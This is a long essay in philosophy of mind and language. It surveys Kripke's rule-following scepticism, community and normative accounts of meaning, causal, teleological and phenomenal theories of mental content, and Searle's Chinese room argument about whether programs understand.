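Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He didn't endorse the argument himself, and presented it as Wittgenstein's thought had struck him. It uses an invented function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she always used "plus" to mean quus, a function that agrees with plus for all the numbers she has dealt with but gives 5 for 68 and 57. If so, she should answer 5 to go on using the word in the same way. Every sum she has done fits this suggestion. (Most adults have added larger numbers, but everyone has a limit, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus beyond it.) Kripke admitted that the suggestion is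 crazy, but if it is false, it seems that some fact about her must make it false.

Even if she remembers learning a general method, such as counting out two heaps of stones and then counting them all together, she has only ever counted heaps below a certain size. The sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that gives 5 for larger heaps. A mental picture of the heaps wouldn't settle what she meant, because it can be applied in more than one way. A special feeling when she adds doesn't determine what the answer to 68 + 57 ought to be, any more than a headache would.

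As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic lets a speaker have perfect access to everything in her mind and her past behaviour, so poor memory isn't the problem. If she still can't find a fact that made "plus" mean addition, the sceptic concludes that there wasn't one. By the same argument, there can't be a fact about what she means now either, since tomorrow the sceptic can ask the same question about today.

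The argument threatens thoughts as much as words. Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), stresses that if someone means plus by a sign, there are infinitely many truths about how they should apply it. The thought of addition also has infinitely many applications. So saying that the woman's word gets its meaning from a thought doesn't help unless something determines that the thought is about plus rather than quus.

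### What she would have said

A natural reply is that she meant plus because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. On this view, what a word means depends on the speaker's dispositions as well as on what she has done. But her dispositions are also limited, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and she isn't disposed to give their sum. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from addition only for numbers like these.

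Simon Blackburn compared a person who can add to a fragile glass. The glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on a planet near Alpha Centauri, even though it would crumble long before it got there. He thought we could likewise ask what the person would answer if her ordinary habits could continue without limit. Boghossian saw a difference between the two cases. The glass could be on that planet and still be the same sort of glass, but she might need a brain the size of the universe to add very large numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but no one would take that as evidence that she has the makings of a world champion.

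People also make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If he means whatever function fits his dispositions, he doesn't mean addition and his answer is right. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers that people reliably give when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. Critics reply that a clear-headed person might mean some variant of quus and reliably get it wrong by giving the sum. They argue that Warren can't rule this out without assuming that she means addition. Their objection seems too demanding, because Warren could say that to mean addition is to reliably give the sum in good conditions. The problem of very long numbers is harder for him to avoid.

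Kripke's last objection was that a speaker's dispositions concern what she will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. Many philosophers doubt that meaning creates obligations, but they still accept that a word's meaning makes some uses of it correct and others incorrect. The other two objections require only this distinction.

David Lewis thought the sceptic had overlooked that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, which treats small numbers one way and large ones another. That makes addition a better candidate for what she meant. If he is right, some patterns really do continue in the same way, whatever anyone thinks about them, which would help with Sugden's problem about extending a convention. However, Lewis took his notion of naturalness from the properties that figure in laws of nature, and Boghossian doubts that it applies to mathematical functions.

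### Agreeing with the neighbours

Answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means addition. He asks instead when other people may say that she does. They may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and if her mistakes are of a familiar kind. This agreement matters to a customer who asks a grocer for five apples, because he wants the grocer to count as he does. If we consider the grocer in isolation, we can say only that he does whatever seems right to him, but his customers can tell him that he has miscounted.

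But a community's members have also added only finitely many numbers, and none of them could add the longest ones. If everyone in a village forgets to carry, they will all agree that 19 + 19 is 28. Wright (1984) held that appealing to a community ultimately explains objective meaning no better than appealing to a solitary speaker. Kripke had anticipated part of this objection. He denied that the right answer is by definition whatever the community would give, because that would be the disposition theory applied to a group. He claimed only to describe when people say that someone means addition.

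This avoids the objection only by giving up an explanation of what makes 125 the right answer. It may also be unstable. If people may say "she means addition" in some circumstances and not in others, that sentence has conditions of correct use too, and a sceptic can suggest that those conditions will change in the future. So a community's agreement explains how people discover and correct one another's errors, but not what makes something an error.

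According to Johannessen, most Wittgenstein scholars attacked Kripke for forgetting the second part of the passage about the paradox, where Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding. John McDowell, who also thought Kripke had misread the passage, argued that the paradox arises only if we assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can agree or disagree with anything outside. If the woman's understanding of "plus" is not another sign that needs interpreting, the question about quus does not arise.

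Boghossian has since found another regress. To apply a rule to a new case, a person seems to have to infer what it requires there, and inferring is itself following a rule. Quine's regress about logic had the same form. Alexander Miller answers that a trained person applies the rule directly, without inferring anything, and that training in a custom enables her to do this. But he doesn't think we can describe such training and customs without mentioning meaning. His answer may be correct about people who already live among speakers, but it can't explain how there came to be any speakers.

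### Norms that nobody has stated

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars set out a regress that arises if learning a language is learning to obey its rules. A rule for the word "cow" is a sentence about that word, and a child can't obey it unless she understands it. So before she can learn English, she needs to know another language for stating its rules. She would need a third language to learn that one, and so on, so she could never begin.

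Sellars concluded that there must be a middle case between obeying a rule and happening to act as it requires. A honeybee has no plan of its dance, yet each move occurs because it belongs to a complicated pattern that helped earlier bees to survive. A child's first words are similar. Her parents smile when she says "cow" to a cow and correct her when she says it to a horse. She comes to speak as the rule requires because they know the rule, though she couldn't state it herself.

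Robert Brandom made this idea the starting point of *Making It Explicit* (1994). He rejected two accounts of norms. The first, which he called regulism, holds that every norm is an explicit rule. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, so each rule would need another to govern its application. The second, regularism, holds that a norm is just a regularity in what people do. But the same finite behaviour fits many regularities, as the sceptic's example shows, and someone who departs from a regularity has not necessarily done anything wrong. For example, a man who always walks to church makes no mistake if he takes the bus one Sunday.

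Brandom thought that norms are at first implicit in how people treat one another. If the farmer says that there is a cow in the lane, her neighbours treat her as committed to there being an animal in the lane, and they will object if she later denies it. They may also ask how she knows, which is to ask whether she was entitled to say it. The meaning of her sentence is roughly what it commits her to and what would entitle her to say it. Explicit rules come later, when people put into words what they already do.

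In *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"*, Margolis (2013) calls much of Brandom's story about his predecessors fiction, and he doesn't think Sellars or Brandom gave us much reason to worry about the regress. He may be right about the history, but the argument against regulism doesn't depend on it. Brandom's positive account is more doubtful. Knowing which noises people may make, and which others they must then make or avoid, may not settle what any of them mean. Critics say that a pattern of permitted and forbidden noises fits more than one interpretation, just as a pattern of actual noises does.

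Hannah Ginsborg offers a more modest version that needs no community. She thinks a speaker means something by a word if the speaker is disposed to use it in certain cases and takes those uses to be appropriate. The speaker need not know any rule that makes them appropriate. The same critics ask what makes the speaker's sense of appropriateness favour plus over quus.

### Haugeland's baseball team

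In "The Intentionality All-Stars" (1990), Haugeland compared the main theories of intentionality to the bases on a baseball field. He asked, "How can there be norms among the atoms in the void?" (quoted in *Intentionality and the Problem of Transcendental Friction*, 2014). Neo-Cartesians such as Fodor put the source of content in the mind. Neo-Behaviorists such as Quine and Dennett start from other people's descriptions, and credit a creature with beliefs and desires if this helps to explain and predict what it does. Haugeland pointed out that one could also credit a mousetrap with wanting to kill a mouse and believing that the mouse is within reach.

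Haugeland counted Sellars, Brandom and himself among the neo-Pragmatists, who put the source of content in social life. He described original intentionality as a "social institution", kept up by "communal conformism". This fits the definition of original intentionality if the content of the practice as a whole doesn't derive from the intentionality of anything else, even though each person's thoughts get their content from the practice. The view also gives a simple account of Burge's patient, who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient can be wrong by his community's standards whatever he is disposed to say.

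Veit considers the Neo-Pragmatist view too restrictive, because it denies original intentionality to animals, to robots without a social life and even to people who grow up alone. A scrub jay that digs in the wrong place for its food seems to have made a mistake, though no other jay has ever corrected it. The jay also seems to have more than the as-if intentionality of the thirsty lawn, because its memory explains where it digs, whereas the lawn's supposed desires don't explain why it is turning brown.

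### The first correction

Infants are less of a problem than jays for the view that content comes only from a practice of correcting one another. A baby who says "cow" may not mean anything by it yet, but the adults around her do, and they treat her as a speaker until she becomes one. The first speakers, however, had no one to teach them. On this view, the practice had to begin among creatures whose states were about nothing, and it is hard to see how such creatures could notice a mistake.

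In an earlier article, Haugeland imagined creatures that tend to copy their neighbours and to put pressure on any that behave differently. These tendencies need not involve thoughts, any more than a herding instinct does. A group like this will come to share habits and defend them. But pressure can change behaviour without correcting it, as an electric fence does with cows. If the creatures put pressure on a deviant only because they are built to, this looks like regularism again, with a second regularity in how they respond to behaviour. If they do it because they think the deviant has gone wrong, they already have thoughts with content, and premise (2) is true.

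Hutto and Satne raised the difficulty that joining a practice seems to require content. They answer it by denying that intentionality always requires content. They think a basic kind of directedness, which they call Ur-intentionality, involves none. A newly hatched chick pecks at grain because its ancestors did well by responding to grain. Its behaviour is directed at grain, but on their view the chick doesn't represent the grain as food or as anything else, and nothing in the chick is true or false. Creatures with this kind of directedness could keep track of and copy one another, and gradually build up practices. Content would begin with those practices, above all with public language.

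Rosenberg, who thinks that nothing has content, doubts there is room for such a state. It has to be more than selective response, or a Venus flytrap would have it, and less than representation. It must therefore allow a creature to make a mistake without being in a state that is false. But this combination isn't absurd. A chick that pecks at gravel fails to get food, which is what pecking is for, much as a heart can fail to pump. Neither failure is a falsehood. Veit objects more broadly to Hutto and Satne's proposal that the three camps work together, because he sees no reason why approaches that have failed separately should succeed together.

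It is harder to explain how a call can be false than how it can fail. Suppose one of these creatures gives the leopard call when there is no leopard, and the others bite it. The caller has wasted their time and will probably call less often in future, but neither fact makes its call a false statement about leopards. Hutto and Satne can reply that no single bite or call has to mark the change. Over many generations, the creatures might begin to use the call when no leopard is near, to challenge it and to withdraw it, until there is no reason left to deny that it has content. This history is plausible, but it better explains when we would start to call the creatures speakers than why their calls would then have one content and not another.

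### Is the practice a convention?

Even if all this works, a shared practice might not be a convention in Lewis's sense. *Meaningfulness, Conventions, and Rules* argues that deliberate misuse of words shows a difference between rules and conventional regularities. Someone who shouts "Ouch!" to fake an injury is not trying to conform to the regularity of saying it when in pain, but he still uses the word with its meaning, and the deception depends on that. The article therefore explains meaning by rules that are in force for a speaker even while he breaks them. Such rules are still conventional in the everyday sense, since other rules would have done as well and these are in force because people mostly follow them, or presume that others do.

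On this account, a community's rules come into force when its members accept them. Accepting and presuming appear to be states with content, so the account is better suited to explaining the meaning of English than the content of the first thoughts. A Neo-Pragmatist who wants to reject premise (2) needs a kind of acceptance that consists only in how creatures treat one another, which is what Haugeland meant his conformists to have.

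Thought may also require communication with others without requiring convention. Claudine Verheggen, developing an argument of Davidson's, holds that nobody could be aware of the possibility of error without having communicated with someone else about a world they share. The two need not use their words in the same way. If she is right, Wittgenstein's followers have good reason to regard thought as social, but premise (1) still doesn't follow.

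Representation could rest on convention if creatures without contentful thoughts can correct one another. They would still need abilities that no convention gave them. They would have to respond to some things and ignore others, learn from approval and rebuke, and find the same things similar. Wittgenstein's teacher shows the pupil examples, encourages him and holds him back, but this wouldn't work on a pupil who naturally took every example differently from the teacher. Parents can teach a child the word "cow" by pointing at a cow, but only if she already tends to look where they point.

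## Representation without convention: resemblance, cause, function and consciousness

A child who looks where her parents point can pick out a cow before she has a word for it. If her perception is already about the cow, premise (1) is false, and something other than convention must give the perception its content. Fodor thought that physicists would never list aboutness among the basic properties of things. In a passage that Speaks quotes, he concluded that "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Some philosophers have tried to explain aboutness in terms of resemblance, causes or biological functions. Others think that conscious experience is about things without depending on anything else.

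A source of original content must work without an interpreter, or the regress would start again. It must also allow for error, which a hoofprint doesn't.

### Pictures

Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that resemblance isn't what makes a painting of a cow about a cow. He pointed out that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetrical. The cow resembles the painting as much as the painting resembles the cow, but the cow isn't about the painting. Resemblance also fails to pick out one object among several that look the same. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes from Dennis Stampe, a photograph shows Judy and not her identical twin Trudy, although it looks equally like both. It would still be a photograph of Judy if it had come out looking very little like her.

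Goodman held that a picture represents something only as part of a symbol system, which pairs marks with things. On his view, any such pairing counts as a system, so there is one in which the Mona Lisa stands for Socrates. He wrote that "almost any picture may represent almost anything" and concluded that pictures are no less arbitrary than words.

*Depiction and Convention* answers Goodman with a parallel from language. On Lewis's definition, English is a function from sentences to truth conditions, and that function couldn't have given "Snow is white" any other condition. By Goodman's reasoning, convention would then have nothing to do with what the sentence means. But it does, because convention determines which of the many possible languages a population speaks. Resemblance may likewise determine which of the many possible symbol systems people use when they paint. The system that pairs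 the Mona Lisa with Socrates exists only in the sense that there is a language where "cow" stands for wolves.

The way people learn to understand pictures also counts against Goodman. Abell observes in *Against Depictive Conventionalism* that someone who can interpret a few pictures in a given style can interpret new ones without instruction, provided she would recognise the things they show. But a fluent English speaker who can recognise a hedgehog may not know that "ilspile" means hedgehog. If every picture needed its own convention, a new picture would be as hard to understand as an unfamiliar word.

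A conventionalist could reply that the conventions are for depicting colours, shapes and textures, and that people combine them to interpret new pictures. Abell objects that people can't follow a convention without some grasp of what they are conforming to, and that painters and viewers don't notice the parts of a picture that these conventions would govern. This objection relies on Lewis's account of convention, so someone who preferred Millikan's could resist it. It would still be odd if people learned an arbitrary code for shapes and colours from so few examples. Abell allows that convention may have a smaller role when several arrangements of marks would resemble a thing equally well and people settle on one of them.

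So Goodman was probably wrong about pictures, but this doesn't help stop the regress. A damp patch on the barn wall may look exactly like a cow, but it isn't about cows unless somebody uses it to show one. Resemblance helps explain why the painter's marks are about a cow and not a wolf, but only because the painter and her viewers can already see and think about cows, so it fails the first test.

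### Matching structures

Gerard O'Brien, who set out the regress of interpreting rules within a single mind, thinks a more abstract kind of resemblance can stop it. The relations among the farmer's brain states might match the relations among things outside, even though nothing in her brain is brown or has four legs. Similarly, the heights of the mercury in a thermometer have the same order as the temperatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such theories are more plausible than crude resemblance theories, because a representation and its object need to share only a pattern of relations.

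Suppose a scrub jay has one inner state for each place where it has hidden food, and the closer two places are, the more strongly their states are linked. The jay could then plan a short route by passing from each state to the one most strongly linked to it. The structure of this inner map guides the bird directly, so nobody has to read the map or know a rule for interpreting it.

But the same structure matches many things. Five states that differ only in strength match five temperatures, five hills in order of height and five popes in order of election. If the jay's states were about whatever they matched, they would be about countless things at once. They also could never be wrong, because a map with two hiding places swapped would be an accurate map of some other garden. Goodman's point about symmetry applies too, because the garden matches the map just as the map matches the garden.

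The natural remedy is to say that the map is of this garden because the jay uses it to find its way around it. Robert Cummins seems to have held a view of this kind, on which a representation's function determines what it is aimed at and its structure determines how it represents that thing. The map can then be wrong, because it is aimed at a garden it doesn't match. This view is sensible, and it explains how one inner state could contain so much detail. But it means that structure alone isn't enough for representation, since something else has to connect the map with the garden.

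### A cow on a dark night

The connection might be causal, as it is in the photograph of Judy, which is of her because she was in front of the camera. On the simplest causal theory, a symbol is about whatever causes it to appear, so a symbol that appears in the farmer's brain because she sees a horse is about horses. This theory needs no interpreter, because horses would cause the symbol whether or not anybody knew that they did.

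However, it fails the second test. On a dark night the farmer meets a cow in the lane, and the horse symbol appears. Intuitively, she has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if the symbol is about whatever causes it, and cows on dark nights are among its causes, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she was right. Any other mistake would also count as correct, because its cause would become part of the symbol's content. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement.

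The problem extends beyond error. An old saddle may remind the farmer of a horse she rode as a girl. She has made no mistake, but her horse symbol isn't about saddles. When she sees a horse, the theory also has to explain why she is thinking of the horse and not of later causes of the symbol, such as the light the horse reflects or the pattern it makes on her retinas. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat solving both problems together as a further challenge, which they call "the hard problem" for theories that define content by causes and probabilities alone.

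One could count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. At noon, the farmer wouldn't mistake a cow for a horse. But a horse still produces a pattern on her retinas at noon, so the symbol could still mean that pattern. Fodor also asked why a symbol that means "horse" in daylight should go on meaning "horse" after dark. One could just as well say that its meaning changes at dusk to "horse or cow".

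In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske relied on learning instead. A teacher trains a pupil until the symbol appears for horses and not for other things. If a cow sets it off after the lessons have ended, the pupil has made a mistake. Fodor replied that a cow passing on a dark night during the lessons would have set off the symbol too, so the pupil may have learned to detect horses or cows on dark nights from the start. If the symbol is about horses because the teacher meant her to learn about horses, its content depends on the teacher's thoughts, and the theory again needs an interpreter. It is also hard to say when anyone has finished learning.

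### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution starts from a difference between the two causes. Cows on dark nights set off the farmer's horse symbol only because horses do, and because a cow can look like a horse in the dark. Horses would set it off even if nobody had ever mistaken a cow for one. He proposed that a symbol means "horse" if:

1. It is a law that horses cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because horses do, and horses don't depend on it in the same way.
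3. This dependence holds at a single time, and doesn't consist in one cause having come before the other.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but the dog's saliva isn't about food. Once the dog has learned the connection, the bell may still make it salivate even if food no longer does, so the bell's effect depends on food's effect only historically.

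The theory seems to give the right result for the cow. If horses could no longer trigger the symbol, cows on dark nights couldn't either. If the farmer carried a good torch, cows would no longer trigger the symbol, but horses still would. The symbol's content is therefore "horse", and the farmer was wrong about the cow.

But the symbol is presumably a pattern of activity in nerve cells, and a surgeon with an electrode could produce that pattern even if horses could not. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa pointed out that almost any symbol will have causes like this, so condition 2 will hardly ever hold. Fodor could exclude electrodes by considering only people whose brains are intact. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, this seems to require a notion of a brain working properly, which theories of biological function are meant to supply.

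Even without the electrode, it is puzzling that a cow's effect on the farmer's nerve cells should depend on what horses can do. The obvious explanation is that the farmer takes the cow for a horse and her symbol means "horse", but Fodor can't use this explanation because his theory is meant to explain where that meaning comes from. He seems to have described how mistakes depend on a content the symbol already has. That dependence would be a useful test of what a symbol means, but it wouldn't give the symbol its meaning.

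### The frog and its dinner

Dretske later combined causes with functions, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This would allow for misrepresentation, because a state can fail to perform its function even though indication itself can't be false. He tried the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they are safe because oxygen is deadly to them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they swim up and die. Dretske hoped that this was a natural case of misrepresentation. But he found that one could equally well say that the magnets' function was to indicate local magnetic north, not low oxygen, in which case they had worked correctly and misrepresented nothing.

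Ruth Millikan argued that he should have looked at what the systems that use a state need in order to succeed. The mechanisms that steer the bacteria don't need north, since swimming north helps only if there is less oxygen there. So the state is about oxygen, and it is false when the bar magnet misdirects the bacteria.

Millikan and most of her allies hold that a thing's function is what natural selection, or some similar process, favoured things of its type for doing. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so selection can set a standard without anyone intending it. Philosophers dispute whether such standards are really normative, but the theory needs only the distinction biologists already draw between working and malfunctioning.

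Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, and a slap that follows a harmless noise is false. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of vision, the frog's eyes and brain produce a certain state, and the system that catches prey responds by shooting out the tongue. On Millikan's theory the state means roughly "there's frog food", because this system fed earlier frogs, and so helped them to survive, only when there was food where they snapped. A frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it, and in that case the state is false.

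This passes both tests. The system that moves the tongue is a consumer, but it doesn't understand or interpret anything. The state also doesn't have to be reliable, as it would on Dretske's account. A frog could snap mostly at drifting leaves, as long as it caught enough flies to explain why frogs still have the habit.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

The difficulty is showing that the frog's state means food and not something else. Fodor supposed for simplicity that all the small, dark, moving things around a certain pond were flies. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so he thought selection couldn't determine which of them the state was about. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for making noise. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because frogs got their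 food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so the flies' appearance and their nourishment both help to explain why the mechanism spread.

The philosopher Karen Neander thought that the frog's state was about how its prey looks. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestor had it, and no frog's eyes have ever been sensitive to nutritional value. The visual system's function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the state represents. On this view the boy's pellet doesn't make the frog's state false. The frog can still make mistakes, as when a frog with a damaged brain tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

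Toads make the choice clearer. Neander explains in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* that a toad normally starts hunting when it sees a long, thin shape of about the right size moving lengthwise, as a worm does. Certain cells in the toad's brain then fire rapidly. A strip of cardboard moved lengthwise will also make them fire. A stunned cricket moved sideways normally won't, but it may if the toad has brain damage. If the firing means food, the toad is wrong about the cardboard and the brain-damaged toad is right about the cricket. If it means a worm-like thing, the reverse is true.

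Neander's reading fits the way scientists explain vision. They generally assume that an animal represents the visible features of a thing before it represents anything it can't see directly. Against this, Millikan asks how a tortoise could ever think there was food in a certain direction if it could represent only what affected its senses, since nobody can see that a leaf is nutritious.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, perhaps the sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. By Millikan's theory, the state means that there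 are fewer snorf in this direction, and she accepts this result. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a pack of snorf, the kimu would walk up to it. It is hard to believe that such an animal is thinking about snorf at all, and more plausible that it just likes red.

Perhaps the frog's state doesn't have just one of these contents. Nicholas Agar combined them and suggested "small, dark, moving food". Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in a creature that doesn't have separate beliefs and desires. This is plausible for frogs, since a frog does so little with the state that the difference may not matter. But a person like the farmer can think about flies without thinking about food, and she can easily say which she means. In a comment on the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan said that no existing informational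 or functional theory could pick out contents as fine-grained and determinate as those we usually attribute to people's mental representations.

The theories also have to explain thoughts that didn't help anybody's ancestors, such as thoughts about quarks or democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance round a magnolia tree on a starry night with two carrots for horns. Presumably nobody has wanted this before, so selection can't have favoured the desire for its results. One reply is that the desire consists of simpler ideas, each with its own history. Millikan offers another reply, using the example of an octopus whose skin forms a pattern that no octopus has ever had. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal against that particular seabed, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of matching whatever seabed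 is there. In the same way, a capacity to learn could give new ideas functions that no earlier idea had. This is promising for ideas such as the idea of a neighbour's face, but nobody has yet shown in detail how it would work for quarks.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles happen to collide in a swamp and form an exact physical copy of him. Swampman goes home and talks to Davidson's wife and friends, who notice nothing wrong. But he has no ancestors and no past, so on the theory that functions come from a history of selection, neither his heart nor anything in his brain has a function. On this theory, then, nothing in him is about anything. He doesn't believe that he is sitting in a chair, and the remarks he appears to make express no thoughts.

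Davidson raised the case as a possible objection to his own view that content depends on a person's history but not on natural selection. Everyone agrees that Swampman can't remember Davidson's childhood, because Swampman didn't have a childhood. But many people find it incredible that he can't even see the chair.

Dretske tried to weaken this reaction with a story about a car. A freak storm in a junkyard produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the fuel runs low. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, or for any other purpose, so it hasn't failed to do anything and it would be a mistake to call it broken. We may be making the same mistake when we credit Swampman with thoughts, because in ordinary life anything so intricate has a history of selection or design. Millikan and Neander add that they want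 to find out what thought is in the creatures that exist, as chemists discovered what water is, rather than analyse what people mean by "thought". Swampman's apparent thoughts could then turn out not to be thoughts, just as the XYZ on Twin Earth isn't water.

These replies show that the example doesn't refute the theory, but they are less convincing if Swampman is conscious. Many philosophers think that what a person experiences at a given moment depends only on the state of his body at that moment. If so, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson. When Swampman looks at a tomato, it seems to him that something red is in front of him. This experience appears to be about something, although he has no history to give it a function. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman is conscious. Others accept that he is conscious and conclude that consciousness is the source of content.

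### Content from experience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness that consists in conscious experience, or in what it is like to be in a certain state. The phenomenal intentionality theory holds that this kind of aboutness exists and that any other kind depends on it at least in part.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who argued for the view in 2002, describe someone who sees a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. She sees the red as the colour of an object at a certain distance from her in a room, rather than experiencing redness and then working out that it belongs to a pen. They conclude that to anyone having this experience, it would seem that such things were in front of them. Two people whose experiences were the same throughout their lives would therefore share many perceptions. Since accepting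 that something is so also feels a certain way, they would also share the beliefs that go with those perceptions, and eventually much of the rest of their thinking.

Charles Siewert's argument is more directly about interpretation. If things seem to a woman exactly as they do when it looks as if there is an X-shaped object on the wall, then it does look that way to her. The way things look to her is accurate if the object is there and inaccurate if it is not. Apparently nobody has to assign a meaning to her experience first. A critic may suspect that an interpretation always accompanies the experience and is what allows it to be accurate or inaccurate, and Siewert spends more than twenty pages trying to rule this out. It is much harder to imagine the experience of seeing an X on the wall without its seeming that something is there than to imagine the letters of "gift" with another meaning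 or none.

If this is right, experience passes both tests. But the argument shows only that the experience and its content occur together. Brie Gertler objected that the content could give rise to the experience, rather than the reverse. Dretske and others have defended roughly this kind of theory of consciousness. On such a theory, Siewert's observations would all be true, but the source of content would still need explaining.

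Defenders of the view that consciousness is the source of representation answer that the other candidates couldn't be. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget argue that it is mysterious why a causal link to something should make anyone represent it, whereas a person can't have a reddish experience without representing red. Woodward says that causal relations alone can't make anything be about anything, and calls this the "Real Problem" for causal theories. Uriah Kriegel bases a further argument on things that don't exist. People can think about Bigfoot, but Bigfoot has never caused anything and nobody can stand in a relation to him. Kriegel infers that thinking about Bigfoot isn't a relation to anything, and that it most likely consists in having a certain kind of experience. Bourget keeps experience as the source but rejects this inference, because he takes experience itself to be a relation,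 for instance to abstract properties.

Some supporters also claim that only experience can make a thought determinate. Nothing in the farmer's behaviour or surroundings seems to settle whether she is thinking of rabbits or of attached rabbit parts, or whether she means plus or quus, but the thoughts are supposed to feel different. This requires thoughts to have a feel of their own, apart from any words and pictures that accompany them. Horgan and Tienson use the example "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The sentence sounds the same on both readings when said silently, yet they think the experience of understanding it changes. The philosopher Robert Wilson tried a similar experiment on himself. When he first thought that George Bush was President, he had television images in his head. He thought it again after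 doodling and walking round the room, and noticed nothing that was distinctly about Bush. Introspection is unlikely to settle this disagreement.

### What the farmer believes while milking

If content comes from experience, it is hard to see how the farmer's belief that Paris is in France can have content while she is milking and not thinking about Paris.

Searle answered that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. The farmer's belief is about Paris because, if someone asked her, she would consciously think of Paris. This works well for beliefs about geography, but less well for a belief that guides her without coming to mind. Her belief that the third step of the ladder is loose, for example, may show only in where she puts her feet. Horgan and Tienson allow such states to get their content from how they interact with conscious ones. This is more flexible, but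 it relies on the kind of causal role that was supposed to be too weak to determine content.

On Kriegel's view, an unconscious belief has the content that an ideal interpreter would give it. This brings back an interpreter, but it needn't restart the regress, because the interpreter's own conscious thoughts already have their content. Surprisingly, it also makes the farmer's belief about Paris a case of derived intentionality. Mendelovici makes the stronger claim that all content belongs to experience. The farmer's belief is then about nothing while she is milking, unless it involves some experience that she isn't aware of. Mendelovici thinks certain unconscious states can involve such experiences.

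In a May 2026 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Bourget (2025) in support of the moderate view, on which unconscious states may have content but get it at least partly from conscious ones. It also lists White's (2026) defence of the claim that experience is more basic than the content it gives rise to. The moderate view is easier to believe than Mendelovici's, because people explain most of their actions by beliefs they aren't thinking about. But no version explains why some physical things have experiences at all, so if the theory is true, the regress ends in something nobody yet understands.

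### What a built system would need

If matching structure were enough, a machine's inner states would be about whatever they matched. On the more plausible version, the machine would also have to use those states to deal with what they matched. On a causal theory, its states would have to depend on things in the world in the right way, perhaps through cameras and microphones, but it could be made of anything. On Millikan's theory, it would need a history of selection or learning in which its states persisted because they had helped the parts that used them succeed. On the phenomenal intentionality theory, a machine without experiences would have no original content, however well it behaved.

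## Searle on the symbols in a computer

Some early researchers in artificial intelligence thought that the right program would be enough for a mind, regardless of the machine's cameras, its history or any experiences it has. Searle called this view strong AI. In 1980 he argued against it, saying that a program only moves symbols around and doesn't give them meaning. In 1990 he added a second argument, that nothing in a computer is even a symbol unless somebody treats it as one.

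### The Chinese room

Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it contained general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claim that a computer running this program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand stories.

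Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with more rules that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the rules a "program" and the sheets he returns "answers". Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the rules become so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They are as good as the answers he gives when the same people send him stories in English, but he understands only the English stories and sees the Chinese characters as meaningless squiggles.

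Searle concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand the stories either, since he does everything the computer does.

1. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. Understanding a story requires states that are about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape isn't enough to produce states that are about anything.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding a story.

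Searle supported (3) with the room and with a more ordinary example. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", a computer will print "4", but it does not understand that "4" means four. The people who program and use the computer supply that meaning, so it is derived.

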